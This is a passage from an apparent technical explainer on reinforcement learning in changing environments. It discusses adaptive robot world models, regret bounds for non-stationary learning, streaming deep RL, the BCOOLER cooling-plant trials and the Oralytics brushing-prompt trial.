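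The agent recognised most of the changes and returned to the right model when an old condition came back. Its rewards fluctuated whenever it met a new condition, since it had to learn a model from scratch. After that it recovered quickly, and once it was trained, its rewards varied less than those of all the alternatives.

In one environment, the method needed about 600 observations per condition, compared with about 1,500 for a neural network. The neural network figure comes from an earlier study, so the two were not measured side by side. The agent collects about 600 observations, or three 200-step episodes, during each visit to a condition, so most of the benefit comes on later visits. A robot whose conditions never recur would gain much less.

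The mixture did not always outperform single models. A single Gaussian process trained from scratch showed no obvious drop in performance when the dynamics switched. Neural networks pretrained on ten episodes of every condition matched or outperformed the mixture when they first encountered a condition. They did worse as the tasks became harder, because each update fitted the network to the current condition and erased what it had learned about the others. At the junction, an agent with one neural network kept hitting the oncoming car.

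These tests covered only sudden changes between a few clearly different conditions. A motor that wears out over months changes gradually, and the agent might treat the wear as noise or keep creating new models. The researchers also tuned the threshold for merging models separately for each environment, with values from 10 to 70, which requires some knowledge of how different the conditions will be.

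The mixture agent identifies the present condition but does not predict the next one. *An Online Non-Stationary Simulation Optimization Approach Based on Regime Switching* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds this prediction for problems such as inventory, where decisions don't affect the data. Suppose a manager is 80 per cent sure that demand is normal and otherwise believes it is high. Normal demand turns high with probability 0.05 per period, and high demand persists with probability 0.9. The probability of high demand next period is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22, so the manager weights each order's cost under high demand by 0.22 and its cost under normal demand by 0.78. Xia and colleagues prove that the error from estimating these quantities shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t observations. Even if the manager knew every probability exactly, the next switch would remain uncertain.

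### Walking after an hour

A Gaussian process works poorly with inputs as large as camera images, so researchers often use neural networks for real robots. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained four robots entirely in the real world, without demonstrations. Each robot learned a world model, a neural network that predicts what its actions will lead to. The model predicts compact codes instead of full images, which makes simulation fast and reduces the build-up of errors.

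The robot stores all its experience. One program keeps training the world model on this experience and improves the policy on 16-step sequences generated by the model, while another runs the latest policy on the robot. The two programs run at the same time, so neither learning nor acting has to wait for the other.

| Robot | Training time | Result | Model-free alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 1 hour | Walks | Only learned to roll over |
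| UR5 arm | 8 hours | Moves 2.5 objects a minute | Dropped objects back in the same bin |
| XArm arm | 10 hours | Moves 3.1 objects a minute | Dropped objects back in the same bin |
| Wheeled robot | 2 hours | Drives to a goal | Performed about as well |

The four-legged robot started on its back. It rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up 20 minutes later and was walking after about an hour. The researchers then began knocking it over with a pole. Within 10 more minutes, it learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. These times come from a single training run, so they don't show how much the times vary between runs.

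One of the arms stood near large windows and had trained after dark. At sunrise its performance collapsed. It recovered in about 5 hours, which was faster than training from scratch, and then exceeded its earlier level.

Both tests differ somewhat from the problem of dust in the machine. Pushes put the robot in unfamiliar positions and sunlight changes its camera images, but the motors and floor respond as before. The old records therefore remain correct, and a large enough network can fit old and new data together. If a floor became slippery without looking different, the same action in the same state would have a different result, and training on the old records would make the model's predictions less accurate.

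Wu and colleagues note that many hours of learning wear physical robots out. They filtered out abrupt commands to protect the motors, and someone had to step in whenever the walking robot reached the edge of its training area.

### How a policy exploits errors in its model

A policy trained in a learned model learns to take the actions that get the most reward in that model, including actions that do so only because the model is wrong. Suppose a planner compares 200 action sequences that all have a true value of 5, and the model's errors in estimating those values are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the sequence with the highest estimate, which is the one the model overestimates most, and that estimate is about 7.7.

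A robot that learns while acting corrects some of its model's errors by acting on them. If the model wrongly predicts that a violent kick will carry the robot forward, the robot tries the kick and falls over. The new data improve the model, but only after the fall.

The error can also grow during a simulation, since each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by 1.1 and adds 0.01. The error is about 0.36 after 16 steps and about 11.6 after 50. This is one reason to keep simulated rollouts short. To account for later rewards, DayDreamer uses a second network that estimates the value of the state where the rollout ends. Keeping rollouts short only partly protects against the model's errors, because this second network also learns from simulated rollouts and can pick up their errors.

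Wu and colleagues also prevent the policy's training signal from changing the world model. Otherwise, the system could raise its predicted reward by making the model more optimistic instead of improving the robot's behaviour.

Ensembles reduce the exploitation of model errors by using several models that agree where data are plentiful and differ where they are scarce. If the planner above averaged five models with independent errors, the best-looking sequence would appear to be worth about 6.2 instead of 7.7. In *Generalized Bayesian deep reinforcement learning*, Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues (2024) do something similar with draws from a posterior over neural networks. Their agent picks the policy with the highest average value over several draws, whereas posterior sampling plans for only one. Nobody can calculate the probability of the data for many such networks, so the researchers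 score each network by how closely its simulated transitions match the real ones. In their analysis and simulations, regret fell as the number of draws increased.

Averaging the predictions of several models removes only the errors that differ between them. After an unannounced change, every model trained on the old data may make the same wrong prediction, and their agreement gives false confidence.

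### Robots that adapt pretrained models

A robot can still notice such a change by comparing its predictions with what happens. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a rise in prediction error starts a new round of training. The researchers halved the gear ratio of one joint in a simulated walking figure to imitate a damaged motor. The figure lost its balance and its reward fell immediately, but most measures were approaching their old values within 10,000 steps, or two minutes of simulated time. They repeated this test ten times and also tried the method on a simulated industrial robot and a real one.

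*Multi-Objective Adaptation After Deployment* (2026) explains that remote robots in particular need models of this kind because they have few chances to experiment safely. Testing a new behaviour in a model first helps, but it is hard to keep the model accurate as conditions change.

DayDreamer's robots started with untrained networks, whereas several systems from 2026 start with a model pretrained on a large body of data and adjust only part of it. *AdaWorldPolicy* (2026) uses prediction errors to adapt a robot arm to changes in appearance and in the forces it meets. According to *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026), AdaWorldPolicy does this by updating a small set of extra parameters. The latter paper's own method changes even less, updating only a short internal description of an object's physical properties and leaving the dynamics model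 and the policy unchanged.

Adjusting only a few parameters takes little data and preserves what the robot has already learned. But it fails when those parameters can't represent the change, such as when a joint jams and the adjustable parameters describe only an object's weight.

*WorldSample* (2026) found that a general pretrained video model made poor predictions for a particular robot until the researchers trained it on data from that robot. Data from the robot's own attempts helped the model generalise beyond the demonstrations, apparently because those attempts included failures and recoveries. Robots using the adapted model reached higher final success rates than the alternatives, with less real-world training, although the time saved on long, difficult tasks varied.

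Few of these tests separate a change in dynamics from a change in appearance. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026) separates them with a task in which a robot arm pushes a box to a marker, changing only the physics and keeping the goal and planner the same. Each experiment on the real arm consists of 30 runs.

### Adapting without knowing the amount of drift

A forgetting factor or a window length suits only a certain rate of change, which the designer has to guess. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, show that in theory the guess is unnecessary. They measure dynamic regret, which compares the agent in each round with the best policy for that round. A round can be a single choice in a bandit problem or a whole episode. Over T rounds, their method keeps dynamic regret to the order of

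min { √(LT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T },

up to logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. Here L is one plus the number of changes, and Δ is the total amount of change. No method can do better in general, even one that knows L and Δ.

With nine changes in a million rounds, √(LT) is about 3,200. Fixed windows, constant forgetting and restarts at regular intervals have bounds of order L^(1/3) T^(2/3) at best, or about 21,500, even if the designer knows the number of changes. Steady drift is harder. If the environment changes by a millionth in every round, the second expression implies an average loss of about 0.01 per round that doesn't shrink over time.

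The method, called MASTER, runs several copies of an existing learning algorithm for different lengths of time. In a block of 1,024 rounds, one copy covers the whole block and shorter copies start at random. For a typical base algorithm, about eight of the shorter copies last 16 rounds. The shortest copy scheduled at any moment makes the decisions, while the longer ones pause.

Each copy also provides an optimistic estimate of the best reward available. The method restarts from scratch if rewards fall well below these estimates, as they would when dust gets into the machine, or if a copy earns clearly more than the lowest estimate so far. The second condition helps when the dust has gone but the agent is stuck running slowly, because a fresh copy has no data from past breakdowns and so tries fast runs again.

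The guarantee is weaker for tasks that never restart. For these tasks, the method must be given either how much the environment changes or an upper limit on how long it takes to get from any state to any other. Without either, its regret grows by an additional T^(3/4).

The paper won a best paper award at a leading conference on learning theory. Dawson (2021), in *Bringing Reinforcement Learning to a Dynamic World*, quotes the expectation that users could wrap their existing algorithms in the method to improve performance. But Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, prove that neither test can detect a change unless the run is planned for at least 1.24 billion rounds. For the simplest bandit, with two options, the minimum is 143 billion. In runs planned to be shorter, the method only restarts at random.

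The regret bound is also higher than the largest possible regret until about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. DayDreamer's walking robot takes 20 actions a second. If each action were a round, the tests could start to work after two years, and the bound would become informative after more than 600,000 years. In simulated bandit problems with sudden changes, methods built on standard change detection consistently did better than MASTER. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested only bandits, but the limits they found on the tests and the bound follow from the method's general assumptions.

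### The cost of re-solving after a change

After detecting a change, the agent needs a new policy. *NOMAD* (Colaco, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) reports how long it takes to learn one in a system that classifies events in data streams, such as network traffic. The system first tries classifiers that need little computation and runs more demanding ones only when necessary. The best order depends on how common each type of event is, which can change.

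They compared two ways of choosing the order in which to run the classifiers. The first treats the choice as a Markov decision process and solves it by value iteration. The second is a simple rule that picks the classifier most likely to give a definite answer per unit of computation. Averaged over eight data sets, the first made the system 4.15 times as fast as it was when it always used the best classifier, and the second made it 4.10 times as fast.

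After a shift, re-solving the decision process took 6 to 18 minutes, 12 on average. The simple rule only needs updated frequencies. The paper's text says this update takes 2 to 5 milliseconds, but its results table lists an average of 0.04 seconds, which fits the reported 18,000-fold difference. On one set of network data, re-solving took 8 minutes. At the system's top speed of about 1,500 events a second, over 700,000 events would arrive in that time, and the system would handle them all with an outdated policy. The simple rule returned to its normal cost within 500 events.

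The system detects shifts with the Page–Hinkley test, which keeps a running total of how improbable each event was under the current forecast, much like the total in the workshop example. At the standard alarm level, it detected shifts after 140 to 180 events on most data sets. At two and a half times that level, it took 310 to 450 events.

The 12-minute gap may overstate how slow re-solving is in general. Colaco and colleagues re-estimated the model and repeated the whole calculation after each shift, whereas the warehouse algorithm avoided much of this work by reusing cuts from the previous stage. The fast update also covers only one kind of change, and the system does not adapt if the classifiers themselves become less accurate.

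The mixture agent avoids the wait by planning only from its current state and never computing a complete policy, while DayDreamer avoids it by continuing to improve its policy in the background.

### Learning without a model or stored data

An agent that keeps neither a model nor old data has no model to re-solve and no outdated records. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of such methods, called Stream-X. The agent uses each observation to adjust its neural networks as it arrives, then discards it. The paper lists the X-15's controller as an early example of learning this way.

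The adjustment depends on the temporal-difference error. If an action with an estimated value of 5 earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 6, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the error is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4, so the agent raises its estimate. The idea is old, but it had rarely worked with deep networks. Standard methods store many observations and average over batches of them. When the researchers reduced the store to a single observation, these methods did little better than random actions in most of 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, even after extensive tuning.

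The Stream-X methods make single observations safer to learn from. They rescale the inputs and rewards, keep the signals inside the network within a similar range, and limit the size of each update. To limit updates, they divide every proposed change to a weight by the largest recent change proposed for that weight, so a sudden spike moves the weight by no more than the learning rate. With the same settings for all tasks, they often did about as well as methods that store data.

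In the test closest to the slippery floor, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a surface whose friction switched between 2.0 and 0.02 every two million steps. The streaming agent recovered after each switch, and each time it returned to a surface, its average reward over 60 runs was at least as high as on the previous visit. The performance of SAC, a standard method that here stored a million observations, collapsed after the first switch and never recovered.

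Outdated data can explain only part of this collapse, because the store would have refilled with new data halfway through each period, and smaller stores did not restore lasting adaptation. Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether the streaming agent's advantage comes from discarding data or from the other changes they made. They also cannot tell whether the agent remembers each surface or relearns it quickly.

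The method also ran on a real four-legged robot, which learned to face a given direction in a busy laboratory as people came and went and daylight faded. The robot still had a persistent error after 6 hours, but the error had almost disappeared by 10 hours. This demonstration included no competing method. In another, a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory learned to play the video game Pong from images, and its share of games won rose from 45 to 97 per cent.

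The main drawback is that the agent needs a lot of experience. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that methods without a model learn less from each observation, and suggest that a streaming agent could also learn a model step by step. At 20 actions a second, the two million steps between friction changes would take a real robot 28 hours, while DayDreamer's robot learned to walk in one hour.

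## A commercial cooling plant run by a regularly retrained model

A chiller plant cools a large building by pumping cold water through it. Machines called chillers move heat from the warm returning water into a second loop of water, and cooling towers outside release that heat into the air. Running the towers harder uses more electricity, but it sends colder water back to the chillers, so they use less electricity.

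*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments at two facilities with an agent called BCOOLER. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers had no accurate simulator, so the agent had to learn from the plants while people were using the buildings. A plant yields one observation every five minutes, or about 300 a day. At that rate, the two million steps between friction changes in the streaming robot test would take 19 years.

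### The plant and its limits

At each step the agent receives 50 sensor readings, which the researchers selected from 176, and recommends 12 settings. These include the water temperature for each of three chillers, the flow and pressure of the water, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps to run. Ordinary controllers then operate the equipment to reach them. Without the agent, a fixed set of rules called the Sequence of Operations chooses the settings.

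The agent must respect 59 limits on its settings, which a program can check before the agent acts. Another 24 limits apply to later sensor readings. For example, the supply water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). The agent must predict the effects of its actions to respect these limits. The facility managers tolerated small violations of the limits on readings but no violations of the limits on settings.

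### What the model predicts

BCOOLER's model takes the 50 readings and 12 proposed settings and makes 25 predictions. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, and the others are the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 readings that have limits will reach in that time. The model is therefore a Q-function with a horizon of three steps, and it does not estimate the transition dynamics. It estimates what happens if the agent takes an action now and later decisions are like those in the data.

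The model doesn't predict the next state, so the agent can't simulate a long plan, but errors also can't build up from step to step as they can in a robot's simulation. In *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) took a model-based approach to one of Google's server floors and report that their agent was regulating it safely within a few hours.

Supplying warmer water saves electricity at once, but if the building warms up, the plant has to remove the extra heat later. The model's horizon is too short to include the electricity this uses. The limits on water temperature restrict how much work the agent can postpone this way.

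A chiller may not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so choosing how many chillers to run requires looking two hours ahead. Luo and colleagues used rules based on engineering knowledge and past data to make this choice, and used the model to help choose the other settings.

### Records that hardly varied

The conventional controller's records covered less than a year and held about ten times as much data as BCOOLER collected. Many settings had stayed the same throughout, so a network trained on these records learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's load (the amount of cooling it needs) without using the settings. Its average error was low, but the agent could not use it to predict what would happen if a setting changed.

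The researchers restricted each group of predictions to the settings and readings most likely to matter for it, even when this raised the average error. The model still did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. They then discarded the conventional controller's data and trained only on BCOOLER's, which covered a much wider range of settings. This remedy only works after BCOOLER has run the plant, so it can't help on the first day at a new site.

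### Retraining and checks before release

Every day, the program retrains the model on the data collected so far. It trains ten neural networks with the same design, each starting from different random weights and receiving the data in a different order.

The researchers tested whether a model had learned the effects of the settings by using relationships that engineers already knew and the records confirmed. For example, two chillers use more power than one at a load of 200 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons. Each test starts with a real situation in which two chillers were running, changes the number of chillers in the model's input to one, and compares the predicted change in power with the expected change.

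The researchers collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the errors into a single score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to release a new model. They use the score to compare model designs but don't say whether each day's retrained model had to pass. A model could pass all these tests and still be wrong about an unusual combination of settings, and an agent looking for savings may well choose such a combination.

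### Choosing an action

The agent generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all 59 limits. Most of them are close to the current settings. For each reading that has a limit, the agent averages the ten networks' predictions and adds or subtracts one standard deviation, whichever is less favourable. If the average prediction for the supply water is 44.6°F and the standard deviation is 0.2, the result is 44.8°F, which is within the limit of 45°F. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the result is 45.2°F and the agent discards the combination.

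In 95 per cent of steps, the agent then picks the combination with the lowest predicted power plus one standard deviation. In the other 5 per cent, or about 14 steps a day, it explores within the same limits by subtracting the standard deviation instead. Suppose one combination has a predicted power of 500 kW with a standard deviation of 10, and another has 495 kW with a standard deviation of 30. The agent normally picks the first (510 compared with 525), but when exploring it picks the second (465 compared with 490).

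When exploring, the agent picks a combination at random, favoring those with better scores, but the paper doesn't make clear how strongly. Its formula multiplies the scores by 0.01, which would make all combinations almost equally likely unless their scores differ by large amounts. But the paper also calls 0.01 a temperature, and scores are usually divided by a temperature, which would make the agent pick the top combination almost every time.

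### Handing back control

The building management system ran its own safety checks and could change a setting before it reached the equipment. The conventional controller took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permissible combination. The researchers and Trane, which provided the management system, could also switch BCOOLER off at any time, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. The X-15, by contrast, relied on a pilot who was already in trouble to turn off its adaptive controller.

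BCOOLER's design follows an earlier system for Google's data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the earlier system also made handovers gradual to avoid sudden changes in the plant. Its designers kept it within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings.

Each safeguard has weaknesses. The limits on later readings hold only if the predictions are right. Even if the spread between the networks matched the true prediction error, and the errors were normally distributed, an action that only just passed would break its limit about one time in six. If a setting has no effect on any of the ten networks' predictions, the networks agree about it, so their disagreement can't reveal the fault, but the release tests can. The search through 100,000 combinations can also exploit errors in the model, as a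 robot's planner can.

### Alternating two controllers on one plant

The two controllers alternated daily in a three-month experiment at each facility. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after every handover. They grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and building load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

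Suppose the conventional controller uses 300 kW in cool hours and 600 kW in hot ones, while the agent uses 255 and 570 kW. The agent saves 15 per cent in cool hours and 5 per cent in hot ones. If 60 per cent of the agent's hours are cool but only 40 per cent of the conventional controller's are, the agent appears to save 21 per cent overall. Averaging the cool-hour and hot-hour savings with equal weight gives 10 per cent.

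BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy than Trane's controller at the university and 13 per cent less at the commercial complex. Part of the improvement came from running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers used less energy. Trane's controller was a stronger baseline than usual because engineers had tuned it before the experiments. Both controllers sometimes broke the limits on readings, and they did so about equally often.

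The percentage savings were largest in cool weather at low load, so the average saving depends on how it is calculated. In the example, the two percentage savings average 10 per cent, but total energy use falls by only 8.3 per cent because the plant uses more energy in hot hours. The paper doesn't state whether its average is based on percentages or kilowatts.

### What the comparison can establish

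Slow changes, such as the seasons or dirt building up in a chiller, affect both controllers about equally when they alternate. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in Google's data centres rose from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months, but they measured it against performance before AI control instead of alternating controllers, so other changes in the plants may have contributed.

A week has an odd number of days, so with daily alternation each controller also runs on every day of the week once every two weeks. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) describes designs that deliberately create this balance by reversing the first week's assignments in the second. But strict alternation is predictable, and anything that recurs every two days would affect only one controller. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) uses periods of random length to break up the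 pattern.

*Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* tests random daily switching on two years of records from 639 buildings, with a simulated change to the cooling controls. Compared with measuring before and after a change, random switching improved the accuracy of the estimated savings by a median of 74 per cent and typically took 36 weeks instead of 104. This is good evidence for switching back and forth, but it doesn't show that random switching is better than regular alternation.

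Switching between controllers can also create false savings. Suppose both controllers need 100 units of energy a day, but the agent leaves the building slightly warm, which postpones 5 units until the next day, when the other controller is running. The agent then uses 95 units and the other controller 105, so the agent appears to save almost 10 per cent. Removing the first two hours of data after each handover may not be enough, because walls and floors can take days to return to their usual temperature. Comparing hours with the same load removes much of this bias, since the postponed cooling shows up as extra load.

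Luo and colleagues give no confidence intervals. In three months of alternation, each controller ran for about 45 days, and hours within the same day are not independent. The uncertainty in such trials can be large. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) later tested a learning agent for a month in one occupied house. It saved 20.9 per cent of the heating energy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.6 to 38.3 per cent. BCOOLER's longer trials and alternation should give narrower intervals, but the published results are not enough to work out how narrow.

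The experiments also can't show what daily retraining contributed. BCOOLER's savings grew over time at one facility, and Luo and colleagues say the growth could be due to more data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather. They did not test versions with parts removed, because each would have needed its own long trial. The savings are therefore evidence for the whole system, including the rules for the number of chillers and the engineers' frequent adjustments.

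### What went wrong in operation

Many of the problems came from the limits and the sensors. The facility managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some limits contradicted each other, which left BCOOLER with no allowed action. Others ruled out sensible actions that the conventional controller was taking. The researchers and Trane had to find the conflicts and relax the limits during the experiments.

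Some sensors got stuck, jumped suddenly or gave physically implausible values, and others drifted. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the limit of 45°F applied. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F in the shared pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the shared sensor is right. If that sensor read too low, the agent could exploit the error in the same way, and a check that relied on the same sensor would not reveal the error.

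The plant also changed. Cleaning a chiller makes it more efficient at once, and recalibrating a sensor shifts all its later readings. The model is retrained daily on old data as well as new, so it may adapt slowly to these changes, like the workshop operator after 1,000 fast runs.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the evidence for BCOOLER comes from two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. A more recent system has run in a working data centre in China. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues trained its policy on past records, using a model that does predict how conditions in the server room change. The operator first let the policy control 4 of the 11 air-cooling units in a room, then 6, then all 11. The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in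 two server rooms during 2024 without breaking a temperature limit.

Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent, measured by the ratio of the air-cooling units' electricity use to the servers'. This ratio leaves out the chillers that supply the units with cold water. Since the new controller slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider, the chillers may have taken on some of the cooling work. The units originally used only 4 to 6 per cent as much electricity as the servers, so the saving is about 1 per cent of the servers' electricity use.

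The comparison was also weaker than BCOOLER's. The researchers selected periods with similar server loads and compared some autumn runs with the conventional controller's performance on two days in May. In a longer test, the new controller was more efficient at every server load, but the two controllers ran in consecutive two-week blocks instead of alternating.

Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a new controller that lowered the temperature in a quarter of a heated building. That quarter's heating cost fell by 18 per cent, but heat flowed into it from the other three quarters and raised their heating costs, so the whole building saved only 1.5 per cent. If the controlled part has no direct contact with the outside, none of the apparent saving is real. BCOOLER's figures cover the whole chiller plant,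 but not the fans that blow air through the buildings, which may have to work harder when the water is warmer.

Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on field trials and judged that 71 per cent used methods that may give unreliable estimates. Their averages for commercial buildings, which give longer trials more weight, show how the reported energy saving varies with the design of the trial:

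| Less reliable design | Saving | More reliable design | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated baseline | 23% | Measured baseline | 17% |
| Part of the building | 27% | Whole building | 13% |
| Less than a week | 41% | A week or more | 15% |

The researchers removed more of the less reliable trials at each row, with some exceptions for building size, so 15 per cent is the average for trials that passed all three tests. BCOOLER's savings of 9 and 13 per cent are close to that average, and its experiments used a measured baseline, controlled a whole plant and lasted three months. The 41 per cent figure comes from only four trials. Just 9 per cent of the papers gave confidence intervals.

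Recent surveys describe the same shortage of comparable evidence. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) warns that the savings figures it compiles come from both simulations and field results, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

Saving energy can also make occupants less comfortable. In the house that Mulayim and colleagues studied, the learning agent kept the rooms cooler than a conventional predictive controller did, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. The predictive controller saved 18.1 per cent and kept them acceptably comfortable. The confidence intervals are too wide to show that either method saves more energy than the other.

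The learning agent's advantage was that it needed less labour. The researchers estimate that installing it in another house would take about six days, compared with nine for the predictive controller. Installing a predictive controller in a commercial building can take far longer, and one paper reports 239 person-days. That paper is one of only 13, out of 104 in the review by Khabbazi and colleagues, that discuss costs or related difficulties.

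## A dental-health trial in which the algorithm learned from its participants

A clinical trial leaves less room for changes along the way than BCOOLER's experiments, during which engineers relaxed limits and fixed software. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register a trial in advance, including any algorithm that is part of the treatment. If they change the algorithm partway through, other scientists can't tell exactly what the trial tested. The algorithm may still learn from the participants, but the researchers must decide beforehand how it will learn.

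The trial tested Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. It ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, who joined gradually and took part for 70 days each. Everyone received an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing.

### Whether to send a prompt

The algorithm decided twice a day, an hour before each participant's usual brushing times, whether to send a prompt to their phone. The prompt might contain feedback on recent brushing or a motivational message. The algorithm made 140 of these decisions for each participant.

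The outcome was the number of seconds of brushing, minus any seconds with too much pressure, up to a maximum of 180. Someone who brushed for 150 seconds and pressed too hard for 20 of them scored 130. Scores varied a lot in an earlier study of 31 people who received no prompts. Participants skipped 53 per cent of their brushing sessions, so the median score was zero, while the mean was 63.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the model that predicts the reward R, which is this score minus a penalty explained below:

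R = f·α₀ + π f·α₁ + (A − π) f·β + noise.

Here f is a list of five numbers: a constant, the time of day, recent brushing, the share of recent decisions that led to a prompt, and whether the participant opened the app the day before. A is 1 if the algorithm sends a prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and π is the probability that it sends one. The product f·β is the advantage, the predicted gain from sending a prompt in that situation. Because A − π averages zero in every situation, errors elsewhere in the model, such as overlooking that people brush longer at weekends, don't bias the estimated effect of prompts.

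All participants share the same coefficients, so the algorithm learns from everyone's data at once. People respond differently to prompts, but each person provides only 140 noisy observations. In a simulation run after the trial and based on its data, sharing gave an average score of 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 when the algorithm learned about each participant separately. At the 25th percentile of participants, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The choice hardly mattered in this simulation, although Trella and colleagues conclude that sharing was worth it.

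### A prior from nine people

The prior for the coefficients came from a 35-day pilot with nine people. The researchers fitted the model to each person's data and averaged the results. If a coefficient looked important, they used the pilot's mean and standard deviation. Otherwise they set the mean to zero and halved the standard deviation, a reduction they call arbitrary.

They made one exception. On average, the pilot estimates implied that a morning prompt reduced brushing by about 57 seconds for someone who had not opened the app the day before, with the other features at their midpoints. Opening the app added 53 seconds to the effect, leaving a loss of about 5 seconds. The researchers reasoned that a prompt should not make the next brushing session worse, so they replaced the −57 with zero but kept the 53. The prior therefore predicts a gain of 53 seconds for people who opened the app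 the day before, although the pilot estimates showed no gain for them.

The prior was weak enough for the trial data to correct this. As in recursive least squares with normal noise, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate from the data, each weighted by its precision. The prior for the app-opening coefficient has a standard deviation of 56. If the trial data alone gave an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 10, the posterior mean would be about 11.

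Until 15 participants had joined, which the researchers expected to take about five weeks, the algorithm recorded data but chose its actions using only the prior.

### Weekly updates and a schedule on the phone

After this starting period, the algorithm updated its posterior every Sunday morning and used it all week. In the design simulations, updating daily instead of weekly changed the average score of the chosen version by no more than about 0.2 seconds. Weekly updates also made the post-trial statistical analysis easier to compute.

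A new policy did not always reach the participant, because the app could fetch new decisions only when someone opened it. Participants could not be expected to do that several times a day, so each morning the algorithm produced a schedule for the next 70 days. It used current data for the first day. For the rest of the first two weeks, it reused the latest brushing average and assumed that the participant had not opened the app. After that, it scheduled prompts with probability 0.5. A participant who never opened the app again would still receive prompts, but from an increasingly outdated plan. Staff texted anyone who had not opened the app for five days.

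### A penalty instead of transition dynamics

The Oralytics algorithm is a contextual bandit, so it does not model how a prompt changes later situations. This amounts to setting the discount factor to zero in the Bellman equation.

The designers knew that prompts have later effects, since people who receive too many may start to ignore them. They still decided against modeling the problem as a full Markov decision process. They expected poor estimates of the transition probabilities because they had few observations and the data were noisy, and planning with those estimates could have slowed learning.

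They represented the later effects by a penalty, which the algorithm subtracts from the score only when it sends a prompt:

- ξ₁, if the participant's recent brushing average is above 111 seconds and more than half of recent decisions led to a prompt, and
- ξ₂, if more than 80 per cent of recent decisions led to a prompt.

Both can apply at once. The averages cover the past week and give more weight to recent days. The researchers set ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100 in most of the design simulations and tuned them afterwards. At 100, if a prompt makes a good brusher who is prompted often brush for 10 seconds longer, it counts as a loss of 90.

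In a full Markov decision process, the penalty would correspond to the difference in expected future value between not sending a prompt and sending one. *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* develops the penalty approach for settings with noisy, sparse data. However, the penalty comes from experts' judgement, and the trial data cannot correct it. The algorithm can learn that prompts work less well after a week with many prompts, because recent prompting is one of its five features. But it can't learn how much the earlier prompts caused that decline and send fewer of them sooner.

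The penalty may have had little influence in this trial. In at least three-quarters of the recorded situations, participants had received prompts at no more than about 45 per cent of recent decisions, which is below both thresholds.

### Keeping the probability between 0.2 and 0.8

Ordinary posterior sampling would send a prompt with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the advantage is positive. Oralytics instead converts each possible advantage x, in seconds, into a probability and averages the result over the posterior. The conversion is

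ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6/(1 + 5e^(−0.515x)).

This gives a probability of 0.30 for a prompt with no effect, 0.63 for one that adds 5 seconds and 0.78 for one that adds 10. The design document gives the constant as both 5 and 3, but only 5 matches its stated probability of 0.3 for no effect. Under the prior, the probability of getting a prompt would be roughly 0.7 for a participant who had opened the app the day before and slightly under 0.5 for one who had not.

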